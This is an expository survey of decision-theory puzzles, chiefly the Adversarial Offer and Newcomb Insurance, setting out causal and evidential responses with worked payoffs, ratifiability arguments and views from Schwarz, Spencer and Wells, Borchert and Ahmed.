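A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take either box or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. If she predicted that he would buy the first box, only the second holds money, and if she predicted that he would buy nothing, both do. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer is neutral about risk, so his utilities can be given in dollars. The seller can predict the outcome of any coin or other randomising device he might use.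 The table gives his gain or loss after paying.

| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An evidential buyer works out what to expect from a box given that he buys it. The box he buys holds money only if the seller got him wrong, so

V(box 1) = V(box 2) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

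and he keeps his dollar. The seller does the same sum from her side of the table and expects to make 25 cents on each sale.

A causal buyer can't affect what is in the boxes, so he uses his present credences about them. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. Then

U(box 1) = 3(p₂ + p₀) − 1

U(box 2) = 3(p₁ + p₀) − 1

The three credences sum to 1, so the two values add up to 1 + 3p₀, which is at least 1. At least one box is therefore worth at least 50 cents more than its price, whatever the buyer thinks the seller predicted. Buying nothing is worth 0, so he buys a box. Informally, at least one box must hold $3, so the boxes hold at least $1.50 each on average, and he can't expect both to hold less than $1.50.

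Suppose the buyer is 60 per cent confident that the seller predicted box 1 and 40 per cent confident that she predicted box 2. He then expects to gain 20 cents from buying box 1 and 80 cents from buying box 2, so he buys box 2. But he believes that the seller predicts his choice correctly three times in four. Once he knows he has bought box 2, his credence that it holds money drops from 0.6 to 0.25, and he would gladly sell it for 80 cents. His only new information is which box he bought, and he could have foreseen before paying that he would lose confidence in whichever box he chose.

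Unlike a two-boxer, the buyer can't appeal to causal dominance, because each box loses a dollar in one column of the table. He knows only that in every column some box beats buying nothing, and it isn't always the same box. That alone doesn't justify a purchase. A roulette player may know that either red or black will win and still sensibly bet on neither. The buyer's reason for buying depends on his credences about the prediction, which change as soon as he acts on them.

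Causalists can also criticize the evidential agent, who buys neither box. If the seller predicted this, both boxes held $3 and the agent passed up a $2 profit. He can accept this and still think he chose well, since people who buy a box usually find it empty.

### How good the seller has to be

One reply is that nobody could predict a causal agent well enough to run the scheme. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller needs very little accuracy. A causal agent always buys one of the boxes, so a seller who guessed at random which one would already be right half the time. Suppose that she does slightly better and is right with probability ½ + ε, and let *x* be the prize she puts in the box that she predicts he will leave. To be sure of tempting him, she must make *x* more than $2, because he may think each box has only an even chance of holding it. To make a profit, she must keep (½ −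 ε)*x*, her average payout, below the dollar she receives. Together these conditions give

2 < x < 2/(1 − 2ε)

which leaves some room for any ε above zero. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, the prize can be anything between $2 and about $2.22. Say she chooses $2.10. The buyer values at least one box at $1.05 or more, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents. She pays out $2.10 on 45 per cent of her sales, or 94.5 cents on average, so she expects to gain 5.5 cents. With an accuracy of 51 per cent the upper limit is about $2.04, and with 90 per cent it is $10. The original prize of $3 only works for a seller who is right more than two-thirds of the time, so a less skilful seller has to offer less.

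Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the scheme to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. Suppose an opponent will pay you $6 if you win a round and take $5 from you if you lose. Whatever the opponent is about to play, one of your three moves wins, one loses and one ties, so the three are worth 33 cents on average. A causal agent will therefore always think that at least one move is worth playing. But an online program that Oesterheld and Conitzer cite had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. At those odds, a person would lose an average of about 79 cents on each round that wasn't a tie.

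The people who played the program may not have been reasoning causally. A causalist could say that someone with exploitable habits isn't following CDT, because a true causal agent would either outthink the seller or act too randomly for her to predict. But this reply makes unpredictability a requirement for following CDT, and some agents can't be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller knows. She can predict it perfectly however it works, so the reply implies that no such program could follow CDT, which they find unsatisfactory. They add that someone could in principle copy any deterministic physical agent atom by atom and use the copy to predict its choices.

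A causalist might instead accept that the case is possible but deny that CDT should be judged by it, on the grounds that the theory isn't meant for predictable agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that they have little to say to someone who restricts the theory like this. They expect few decision theorists to do so, because the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the merits of CDT. Predictable agents would also still need another theory for deciding what to buy.

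### The Frustrater

The Frustrater, a case that Joyce compared to the merchant's coin, is a close predecessor of the Adversarial Offer. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe an agent who may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which hold $100 between them. If the predictor, whom they call the Frustrater, foresaw that the agent would take one of the boxes, all $100 is in the other. If she foresaw that the agent would take the envelope, each box holds $50.

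The expected values of the two boxes add up to $100 whatever the agent's credences, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and a causal agent never takes the envelope. But if the predictor is right nine times in ten, someone who takes a box gets $10 or less on average. Spencer and Wells think a rational agent must take the envelope.

They drew on Ahmed's coin case, replacing the coin toss with the envelope. They also give a version without a mastermind, in which a commuter can take either of two highways or a ferry. One highway is always slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies from day to day. The commuter believes that other commuters think as he does, so whichever highway he picks will probably be full. Taking the ferry may therefore be sensible, even though it is never the fastest way home.

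If we subtract $40 from every payoff in the Frustrater, the envelope becomes the option of keeping one's money and the boxes become gambles that cost $40 each, which is almost the Adversarial Offer. The subtraction doesn't change either theory's advice, but it changes the objection to the causal agent, who passes up a sure gain in the Frustrater but hands over money he already had in the Adversarial Offer.

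Before Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper appeared in print, Stuart Armstrong had posted a similar game on an online forum. The player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If the predictor has foreseen the answer, the player loses 1 and has to choose again. If not, the player wins 3 and the game ends. A causal player always thinks that one of the two answers has at least an even chance of winning, which makes it worth at least ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. So he keeps playing and losing against a perfect predictor. His losses may convince him that the predictor is excellent, but he will still play as long as he thinks one answer is no more likely than the other to have been foreseen.

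### Coins, and sellers who punish them

If the buyer in the Adversarial Offer had a coin the seller couldn't predict, he could use it to choose between the boxes. He would find $3 half the time and make an average profit of 50 cents. But CDT doesn't require him to use the coin, because choosing by coin never has a higher expected value than choosing the better box. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a causal agent who settles every tie by alphabetical order obeys the theory and is easy to predict. If the seller always adds an extra cent to the first box, there may not be a tie.

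Other causal agents do toss a coin whenever they are indifferent. To exploit them, the seller can announce that she leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. She can't predict how the coin will land, but she can predict whether he will toss it. With this rule she makes money on average from every purchase, but she may not make a sale. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she predicted a coin toss and, for each box, a 30 per cent chance that she predicted he would choose it. He then gives each box a 30 per cent chance of holding $3, so it is worth 90 cents to him and he won't pay a dollar for it.

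Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest two ways to deal with a buyer who randomises. In one, the seller can watch the buyer. If she sees him toss a coin, or detects the brain activity of someone silently reciting a counting rhyme, she takes the money out of the boxes. Randomising now causes the boxes to be empty, so a causal agent rejects it and chooses between the boxes as if he had no coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think this seller less realistic than one who predicts choices, though some causalists will find her unrealistic.

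The seller's other option is to raise the prize to make up for the buyer's suspicion. A buyer who gives each box a 30 per cent chance of holding money will pay $1 if the prize is more than $3.33. The seller can still profit, but only if the box the buyer chooses holds the prize less than 30 per cent of the time. A suspicious buyer is therefore harder to exploit. The seller has to know roughly how suspicious the buyer is, and needs more than the slight edge that was enough against a buyer without a coin.

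These variants are open to Armendt's complaint about problems that penalise randomising. Spencer and Wells need a similar penalty, and suggest that the Frustrater may severely punish anyone she catches randomising. But, as in Death in Damascus, saying that an agent could toss a coin doesn't settle what an agent without one should do.

### Staying undecided

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects to the assumption that the buyer acts on the credences he had before he began to deliberate. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an act must have the highest causal expected utility at the time of choice. No purchase passes that test, because the buyer comes to prefer the other box as he settles on one. Buying nothing fails it too, because as he settles on that he comes to think that both boxes are full. So he should stay undecided between the boxes, and his indecision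 then works like a free coin. Each box has an even chance of holding $3, and he expects to make

½ × 3 − 1 = 0.50

whichever one he ends up with. This is 50 cents more than the evidential buyer gets by walking away.

That result holds only if the seller cannot foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. If she predicts this correctly with probability *k*, he expects 3(1 − k) − 1 dollars from staying undecided. He breaks even when *k* is two-thirds, and when it is 0.75 he expects to lose 25 cents, the same as if he decided on a box. He then has no equilibrium, just as the traveller in Damascus has none when Death can foresee what breaks the tie.

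Schwarz suggests two responses to this version. The first is that buying nothing seems intuitively better than buying a box, and if a causal agent may act on that intuition, the problem disappears. The second is that the norms of rationality may neither permit nor forbid anything when there is no equilibrium. Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is the right choice.

The first suggestion faces a problem because buying nothing never maximizes causal expected utility. At every point in the buyer's deliberation, the expected utility of buying some box is at least 50 cents higher. To recommend buying nothing, a causalist needs an extra rule for problems without an equilibrium, and the rule that recommended the merchant's coin also recommends climbing Olympus, which is causally dominated. A theory that makes no recommendation avoids this problem, but it doesn't help an agent decide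 whether to hand over a dollar. If he does buy a box, the theory also gives no grounds for calling his choice a mistake.

A causalist who wants to keep the 50 cents must argue that the seller can't foresee how the indecision ends. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues this way about Newcomb Insurance, another unstable problem, and then turns to the Adversarial Offer. He imagines an agent whose current choice appears on a display. A button switches it to the other option, and a hidden timer makes it final at a moment the agent can't anticipate. As soon as the agent settles on one option, the other looks better, so the agent presses the button again. The final choice depends on the exact timing of the presses, which a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could change. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts could predict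 the outcome with even 80 per cent accuracy.

On this view, causal reasoning in an unstable problem is itself a way of randomising. Forbidding the agent to randomise therefore forbids it to use CDT, and Neal thinks this makes the problem uninteresting. He suggests that the Adversarial Offer may be impossible to set up for the same reason, but leaves the question open.

Extending the argument would be difficult, because the seller needs far less than 80 per cent accuracy. An agent might press the button at unpredictable moments and still leave the display on the first box a little longer, perhaps because he reads from left to right. If he ends up with that box 55 per cent of the time, a seller who always predicts it is accurate enough for her $2.10 prize. A causal agent who knew about this habit would correct for it, so the seller has to know something about him that he doesn't know himself.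 But he already believes she does if he believes that she can predict him better than chance even when he is undecided. The argument wouldn't protect a deterministic program either, since the seller can run its code, which gives her the detailed simulation that Neal thinks she would need.

### Choosing only ratifiable acts

Schwarz's test is close to the demand that an act be ratifiable, and Oesterheld and Conitzer consider whether that demand can rescue CDT. A buyer who is certain that he will take one box expects to lose 25 cents on it and to gain at least $1.25 on the other. If he is certain that he will buy nothing, and the seller's mistakes are split equally between the boxes, he thinks that each box has a 0.875 chance of holding money and is worth $1.625 more than its price. So he has no ratifiable act, which leaves none for permissive CDT or best-equilibrium CDT to select.

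The buyer would have a ratifiable act if he could toss a fair coin whose outcome the seller can't predict. If he is certain that he will let the coin choose the box, he values both boxes equally and has no reason to change his mind. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she foresees a toss, a buyer who is certain that he will toss the coin would rather buy nothing, and again no act is ratifiable. One could insist that he must be able to randomise without the seller foreseeing that he will do so. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well then say that Newcomb-like problems are impossible or irrelevant.

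Spencer and Wells distinguish two forms of ratificationism. Principled ratificationism forbids every act that isn't ratifiable. In the Adversarial Offer this rules out both buying and not buying, which can't be right if the agent has to do one or the other. Under lexical ratificationism, the agent chooses a ratifiable act if there is one, and otherwise compares the acts in some other way. Some defenders use V for this comparison and others use U. The version that uses V handles the Adversarial Offer well. It recommends buying nothing, because that has the highest V, and it still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because that is the only ratifiable act.

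But following the rule leads to bad choices in other cases. Spencer and Wells borrow a case from Skyrms in which the agent picks one of three shells after a reliable predictor has filled them.

| | Predicted J | Predicted K | Predicted L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Take shell L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Shell J is the only ratifiable choice, because an agent certain of taking K would prefer L, and an agent certain of taking L would prefer K. So a lexical ratificationist takes J and gets about a dollar, although she would probably get at least $9 from either of the other shells. Spencer and Wells conclude that being ratifiable doesn't make an option any more worth choosing. An agent who takes K will wish she had taken L, but she has little reason to mind because she still gets $9.

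### Imprecise credences and caution

Every calculation so far assumes that the buyer has an exact credence about what the seller predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer think he might more realistically consider several probability distributions at once, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. He could then judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. If the worst distribution for each box gives it a 25 per cent chance of holding money, each box is worth −25 cents and he buys nothing. He would still never choose a causally dominated act. In Newcomb's problem, for example, he would take both boxes, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more on every distribution, so its worst case is also $1,000 better.

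Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, gives a reason to think the agent's credences should be imprecise. Suppose an opaque box is full of coloured balls, some of which have red spots. You know only that exactly three balls are blue and that one of those three has a red spot. If you draw a ball, your credence that it has a red spot, given that it is blue, should be one third. But you have no basis for any particular unconditional credence that it has a red spot. A predictor's track record is similar evidence. You can learn from it how likely a box is to be empty given that you take it, without learning how likely the box is to be empty overall.

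An evidential agent can calculate with the first kind of credence, but a causal agent needs the second kind. Borchert concludes that CDT doesn't recommend avoiding the envelope in the Frustrater, because it makes no recommendation to an agent without precise credences. If she has precise credences anyway and loses money by acting on them, the fault lies with her credences. One can object that every precise credence would make some box better than the envelope. But which box is better depends on the credence, and Borchert denies that the objection gives an agent with no precise credence a reason to reject the envelope.

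The causalist then needs a rule for agents with imprecise credences, and not every rule will help. Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that is best according to at least one of the distributions the agent takes seriously. As Borchert notes, the envelope is not best on any of them, so the rule forbids taking it. The rule would also forbid the buyer in the Adversarial Offer from keeping his dollar. The worst-case rule can recommend the envelope, but Borchert concedes that agents who follow it may sometimes turn down new information in a way many people find hard to defend.

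The protection the worst-case rule gives also depends on how imprecise the credences are. Suppose the buyer's distributions all put the chance of money in each box between 40 and 60 per cent. If the seller offers a prize of $2.60, each box is worth $1.04 even on the worst distribution, so he buys one. She profits if she is right more than about 62 per cent of the time. To be safe, his distributions must include one on which the box he is considering is as likely to be empty as it would be if he bought it. On that distribution, U for the box equals V. He then refuses bad boxes for much the same reason as an evidential agent, although he can still two-box.

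People might favour the envelope simply because they are risk-averse. Solomon argues that this explains Spencer and Wells's intuition, since the boxes are gambles and the envelope is a sure thing. If the agent again has r(p) = p², and is 50 per cent confident that the predictor foresaw her taking the envelope and 25 per cent confident of each box, each box is worth $31.25 to her, so she prefers the envelope's $40. Without risk aversion, step-by-step deliberation doesn't produce this result, because a risk-neutral agent's credence that she will take the envelope falls to zero.

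Solomon allows that an agent with a different attitude to risk may prefer a box to the envelope. So may a risk-averse agent who is confident enough that the predictor foresaw her taking the envelope, since she then thinks that each box holds $50. He thinks causalists can accept this. An argument that every agent should take the envelope, whatever her attitude to risk, would have to appeal to how likely a box is to be empty given that she takes it, and causalists already reject that kind of reasoning.

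Risk aversion makes the Adversarial Offer harder to run but doesn't prevent it. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate a risk-neutral buyer. If he instead has the risk function r(p) = p² and thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted either box, buying a $3 box for $1 is worth 3 × 0.25 − 1, or −25 cents, to him, so he declines. But the seller can raise the prize above $4. At least one box then has an even chance or better of holding the prize, which makes it worth more than a dollar even to him, so he buys. She makes a profit if she is right more than 75 per cent of the time and sets the prize accordingly, whereas with a risk-neutral buyer she needs to be right only just over 50 per cent of the time.

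### Two-boxing without buying a box

Spencer and Wells want to take the envelope in the Frustrater and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They argue that causal expected utility (U) should guide a choice only if the agent can know that a particular option has the highest U, and could still know this given that she chose it. Two-boxing meets this condition in Newcomb's problem. No option meets it in the Frustrater, so they think the agent isn't required to maximise U there. No option meets it in the Adversarial Offer either, so the buyer would be free to keep his dollar.

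The proposal has a drawback, which they show with another case, the Semi-Frustrater. The agent presses a white or a black button with either hand and gets the contents of the box connected to it. The predictor has put $100 in the box whose button she predicted the agent would not press, and nothing in the other. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. But the predictor has scanned only half of the agent's brain, so she is right about 90 per cent of right-handed presses and only 50 per cent of left-handed ones. A right-handed press therefore earns $15 on average and a left-handed press $50.

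Whatever is in the boxes, pressing either the white or the black button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. So each left-handed press is causally dominated, yet Spencer and Wells say that the agent should press with her left hand. They therefore have to give up arguing from causal dominance, and they defend two-boxing by their condition on guidance instead. A causalist who uses the worst-case rule doesn't have to give up that argument, because the extra $5 also raises the worst case and so she presses with her right hand.

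Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, suggest that it is harder than it looks to consistently prefer the envelope in the Frustrater and both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They combine the two problems into one in which the agent may take box A, box B or the envelope for free, or pay $20 for the envelope. One predictor has divided $200 between the boxes as in the Frustrater. The envelope holds $40, but if a second predictor foresaw that the agent would pay, it added another $40 to the envelope and to each box.

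Paying resembles one-boxing, since it is good news about the contents but only makes the agent poorer. Someone who two-boxes should therefore prefer the free envelope to the one that costs $20. Someone who takes the envelope in the original Frustrater should also prefer it to the boxes. So if both intuitions are right, taking the free envelope seems rational. If the predictors are perfect, the evidential values are

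V(A) = V(B) = 0

V(free envelope) = 40

V(paid envelope) = 60

The causal values depend on the agent's credences, but taking the free envelope is always worth $20 more than paying and at least $60 less than one of the boxes. So the free envelope doesn't have the highest value on either measure, or on any weighted average of the two. Paying beats it if V has more than half the weight, and one of the boxes beats it otherwise. A compromise between causal and evidential decision theory that averages their values therefore can't recommend it.

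Borchert and Spencer also test two more elaborate theories, both of which recommend two-boxing and taking the envelope in the original problems. In the combined problem, Dmitri Gallow's theory recommends taking a box, and Spencer's own recommends paying the $20. A causalist can avoid the difficulty by denying that one should take the envelope. But the Adversarial Offer has nearly the same structure, with the buyer's own dollar in place of the envelope, so the causalist would need another reason to tell him to keep the dollar.

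## Newcomb Insurance, a side bet on whether the predictor was right

In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer becomes less confident that a box contains money once he chooses it. Newcomb Insurance, from chapter 7 of Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), adds a second choice after this kind of change in confidence. An agent who follows causal decision theory makes both choices as the theory recommends and ends up $50 worse off than if she had chosen the other option each time.

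An agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Before she finds out what is in it, she has to bet on whether he was right about her. If she bets that he was right, she wins $25 if he was and loses $75 if he wasn't. If she bets that he was wrong, she wins $75 if he was and loses $25 if he wasn't. Schwarz works out the payoffs of the four possible plans in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*.

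| Plan | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet on the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet against him | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet on the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet against him | $175 | −$25 |

One-boxing and betting against the predictor works like insurance. If the agent takes only the opaque box and finds it empty, the predictor was wrong about her, so she wins her bet exactly when the box is empty.

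### The bet both theories recommend

Suppose that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Once the agent has taken one box or two, she is 90 per cent confident that he foresaw it. The bets are then worth

bet on the predictor: 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 75 = 15

bet against him: 0.1 × 75 − 0.9 × 25 = −15

Her bet neither affects whether the prediction was right nor gives her any evidence about it, so U and V are the same. Under both CDT and EDT, she should therefore bet on any predictor who is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

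But each plan that includes this bet does worse, whatever the predictor foresaw, than the plan that reverses both acts. If she one-boxes and bets on the predictor, she wins the bet when he foresaw one-boxing. If she had two-boxed and bet against him, she would have won in the same circumstances, but she would have stood to win $75 rather than $25 and risked $25 rather than $75. The boxes would have held the same amount, so she would have been $50 better off. If she two-boxes and bets on the predictor, she is certain to get $25, but one-boxing and betting against him would certainly have got her $75.

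So whatever the causal agent does first, she completes a sequence that another sequence causally dominates. She ends up with less than she could have had, but she doesn't necessarily lose money, and after two-boxing she finishes $25 ahead. In a later case, Psycho Insurance, Ahmed turns the shortfall into a certain loss.

An evidential agent follows a dominated plan too. Her values are

V(one-box, bet on the predictor) = 0.9 × 125 − 0.1 × 75 = 105

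V(one-box, bet against him) = 75

V(two-box, bet on the predictor) = 25

V(two-box, bet against him) = 0.1 × 175 − 0.9 × 25 = −5

so she one-boxes and bets on the predictor, although the reverse would have paid $50 more. She has never thought that such comparisons decide what to do, since they would also make her two-box in Newcomb's problem. The causal agent does rely on them there, which is why Ahmed directs the case at her.

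She runs into trouble because she holds different things fixed at each stage. Before she chooses, the prediction has been made, but she can still help to make it right or wrong. Let *p* be her credence that he predicted one-boxing. The plan to one-box and bet against him is worth 75, and the plan to two-box and bet against him is worth 200*p* − 25. Whatever *p* is, one of these plans has the highest causal expected utility, so her best plan always includes a bet against the predictor. After she has chosen, she can no longer affect whether he was right, and *p* has moved to 0.9 if she one-boxed or 0.1 if she two-boxed. Either way, she now gives a bet against him only a 10% chance of winning.

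### From acts to sequences

Ahmed targets a familiar argument for two-boxing, that even if the opaque box holds the million, you would get another thousand by taking both. He thinks that people who argue like this rely on a could-have-done-better principle. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, states the principle as saying that it is irrational to choose an option if you know that some "identifiable alternative" would have left you better off in the situation you are in. Someone who buys no lottery ticket may know that one of the tickets would have made her rich, but she hasn't violated the principle, because she can't identify which one.

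Ahmed then assumes that anyone who accepts this principle for single acts must also accept it for sequences of acts. An agent who two-boxes and bets on the predictor knows that she will get $25, and she knows of another sequence that would have got her $75. CDT can recommend each act in her sequence, so a causalist has to reject the principle for sequences. Ahmed doubts that she has any good reason to reject it for sequences but keep it for single acts. If she rejects it for single acts too, she loses her argument for two-boxing.

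The assumption is somewhat plausible. Between the two choices, the agent's desires don't change, and she learns nothing about the box except what her own act tells her. If knowing that she could have had another $1,000 is a reason not to one-box, it is hard to see why it should stop being a reason when getting the extra money takes two steps.

A causalist might doubt the could-have-done-better principle even for single acts. Suppose that Death never makes mistakes about which city a man will be in. If the man rides to Aleppo, he knows that he would have lived in Damascus, and if he stays in Damascus, he knows that he would have lived in Aleppo. The principle therefore makes both choices irrational. A causalist who thinks that at least one of them is permissible needs a weaker principle, and the obvious candidate is causal dominance, which rules out neither city and still supports two-boxing.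 But dominance doesn't answer Ahmed, because one sequence dominates another in Newcomb Insurance. The causalist still has to explain why dominance should matter for acts and not for sequences.

Weirich's explanation, which he first gave in 2010, is a version of the common view that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is. He argues that we should compare only options, not sequences, with their alternatives, because an agent directly controls the options now in front of her but controls a sequence only indirectly.

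Applied to Newcomb Insurance, this clears the causal agent of inconsistency. When she first chooses, she can't select "one-box and bet against the predictor", because she knows that if she one-boxes she will then bet on him. So she is choosing between one-boxing, which will bring her $125 or cost her $75, and two-boxing, which will bring her $25, and neither dominates. If she two-boxes, she then chooses between a certain $25 and a bet that leaves her with either $175 or −$25, and neither of those dominates. She can therefore apply the dominance principle to every act she considers without violating it.

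The sense in which she "can't" select the better sequence remains uncomfortable. Nobody will stop her from one-boxing and then betting against the predictor, but she won't want to. A smoker may refuse to buy nicotine patches because he knows he would stop using them after a week, and we can blame his weak will. The causal agent shows no such weakness, because she expects the act that keeps her from the better sequence to be rational.

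Still, it is hard to say which of her choices was the mistake. An evidential agent in her position would also bet on the predictor, so the bet can't be the mistake. Two-boxing was the better act by causal standards if she thought the box was probably empty. Evidentialists already consider two-boxing a mistake in Newcomb's problem, and the second stage gives them no new reason to think so.

The critic could instead argue that we should evaluate plans directly. John Pollock, in *The logical foundations of decision-theoretic planning in autonomous agents*, argues that agents must often choose actions in groups, so the objects of rational choice are plans. But he also denies that we can define an optimal plan, or that we could reasonably expect agents to find one even if we had a definition, so his view gives only limited support to Ahmed's principle. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision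 theory*, works within CDT and traces a related difficulty to the awkward difference between how causalists value their present and future acts. He proposes a version of the theory without that difference.

A causal agent who chose her boxes and her bet together, as a single plan, would avoid the dominated plans, but in Newcomb Insurance she would have trouble settling on any of the others. If she is certain that she will one-box and bet against the predictor, she thinks the opaque box is probably full. She then values that plan at $75, but two-boxing and betting against him at $155. If she is instead certain that she will two-box and bet against him, she thinks the box is probably empty, values her plan at −$5, and would rather go back to one-boxing. This makes Newcomb Insurance as unstable as Death in Damascus when she has to make both choices at once.

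### Two stable first choices

The problem looks quite different when she chooses one step at a time. If she foresees that she will bet on the predictor, her first choice is between

U(one-box) = 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75

U(two-box) = 25

and one-boxing is better if *p* is above 0.5. When she is certain of one-boxing, *p* is 0.9, so one-boxing is worth $105 and two-boxing $25. When she is certain of two-boxing, *p* is 0.1, so two-boxing is still worth $25 and one-boxing is worth −$55. Both acts are ratifiable. Each city in Death in Damascus gave the man a reason to prefer the other, but here the agent is about to bet that the predictor was right, so she has a reason to do whatever she thinks he predicted.

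The act she settles on may depend on her initial beliefs. On Skyrms's account of deliberation, an agent will settle on one-boxing if her *p* starts above 0.5 and on two-boxing if it starts below. An agent who remembers two-boxing many times before may start with a *p* of 0.3, and so end up two-boxing with her certain $25.

Schwarz thinks that any sensible form of CDT must limit the agent to ratifiable acts. Permissive CDT adds no further requirement, so the agent may one-box or two-box. Best-equilibrium CDT ranks the ratifiable acts by their expected utility conditional on the agent choosing them, which is $105 for one-boxing and $25 for two-boxing, so she must one-box. In a comment on a blog post by Pruss (2025), Schwarz likewise says that the agent should effectively ignore any earlier evidence about what she will choose and jump to the best equilibrium.

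A best-equilibrium agent therefore never takes a certain $25 when she could have had a certain $75. Her sequence of choices is still dominated, because two-boxing and betting against the predictor would have paid $50 more in either state. She needs Weirich's reply, or something like it, as much as a permissive agent does. But the complaint against her is weaker, because people who actually two-box and bet against the predictor lose an average of $5, while she gains an average of $105.

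The $80 advantage of one-boxing comes entirely from the opaque box, since her bet is worth $15 after either act. She expects the box to hold $90 on average if she one-boxes and $10 if she two-boxes, but she can't affect what it holds. So the best-equilibrium rule prefers one-boxing only because it is good news about the box. Schwarz acknowledges this, saying that a better equilibrium is better because it carries better news about the agent's options.

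An evidentialist may wonder why news should count here and not in Newcomb's problem. The causalist can answer that here the news breaks a kind of tie. Each act would do the most good given that the agent is going to perform it, so causal reasoning leaves her with two candidates, and she uses the news to choose between them. In Newcomb's problem, the news would have to override a $1,000 advantage that two-boxing has in every state. This answer seems reasonable, but it makes best-equilibrium CDT something of a compromise. A causalist who won't give news any weight can hold the permissive view, but must then permit the certain $25.

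It is also unclear whether the two choices are stable. The calculation assumes that if the agent had made the other choice, she would still have trusted the predictor. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, raises a doubt about assumptions of this kind. Suppose you take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, nearly certain that the opaque one is empty. If you had taken only that box, you might have expected to find a million in it, or you might have knowingly taken an empty box. Schwarz doesn't find it obvious which, but he thinks one can defend the view that you would have known it was empty.

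He uses this doubt to help permissive CDT with Psycho Insurance, but it would not help the causalist in Newcomb Insurance. An agent who is certain that she will one-box thinks that the box is probably full. If she two-boxed while still believing this, she would conclude that the predictor had probably got her wrong, and she would bet against him. Two-boxing would then be worth 0.9 × 175 − 0.1 × 25, or $155, which is more than the $105 she expects from one-boxing. An agent certain of two-boxing would likewise see that she could one-box, bet against the predictor and collect $75. Neither first choice would be stable. To keep one-boxing as the solution, a causalist has to assume that the agent would still trust the predictor whichever choice she made.

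### When the best plan is not the best series of steps

Schwarz is mainly interested in a principle of consistency between planning and acting, on which every choosable plan is implementable. A plan is choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a menu of whole plans. It is implementable if, at each stage, the agent could rationally choose the act the plan specifies. He considers only ideally rational agents whose basic desires stay the same and who receive no relevant information about the world between choices.

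In Ahmed's original version, it isn't clear that the agent has a choosable plan, since the two undominated plans are both unstable. Schwarz therefore gives her a fair coin. At the first stage she may one-box, two-box, or let the coin decide. The predictor now always foresees which of these she will choose, but he can't foresee how the coin will land. Averaging over heads and tails gives two more rows.

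| Plan | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin, bet on the predictor | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet against him | $125 | $25 |

Tossing the coin and betting against the predictor is now the only choosable plan. If she is certain she will follow it, she thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the plan is worth $75. One-boxing or two-boxing with the same bet would also be worth $75, so she has no reason to change her mind.

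If she instead makes the choices one at a time, she will get a certain $125 from one-boxing, $25 from two-boxing, and an average of $75 from tossing the coin and then betting against the predictor. All three first choices are ratifiable, and one-boxing is the best of them. So best-equilibrium CDT forbids her to carry out the only plan it would let her choose. Permissive CDT lets her toss the coin and then bet against the predictor, so it respects the principle in this case.

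Oddly, the best-equilibrium agent is $50 better off, on average, because she has to choose in steps. Schwarz's explanation is that this gives her better options. She can intend to one-box, in which case the box is certain to be full. An agent who controls both choices together can't rationally intend that, because she would see that two-boxing and betting against the predictor would pay even more. She has to fall back on the coin, and finds the box full only half the time. Whatever the box contains, the coin plan does at least as well as one-boxing and betting on the predictor. Both average $125 if the box is full, and if it is empty, the coin plan averages $25 while the other loses $75. The agent who uses the coin does worse overall because her box is full less often.

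Causalists give much the same account of why one-boxers get rich in Newcomb's problem. So Schwarz can't use the extra $50 as an argument for choosing in steps, just as a one-boxer can't use the million as an argument for one-boxing. But he can use it to explain why we expect choosable plans to be implementable. We normally assume that being able to settle several choices together won't change what we have to choose from, but here it does.

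He adds that an agent who had the power to bind her later choice should not use it. A causal agent would find this advice hard to follow. Suppose she is certain that she will leave the power unused, one-box, bet on the predictor and get $125. She is then certain that the box is full, so she could get $175 by binding herself to two-box and bet against him. Having the power therefore undermines her decision to one-box even if she doesn't intend to use it, and she would be better off never having had it.

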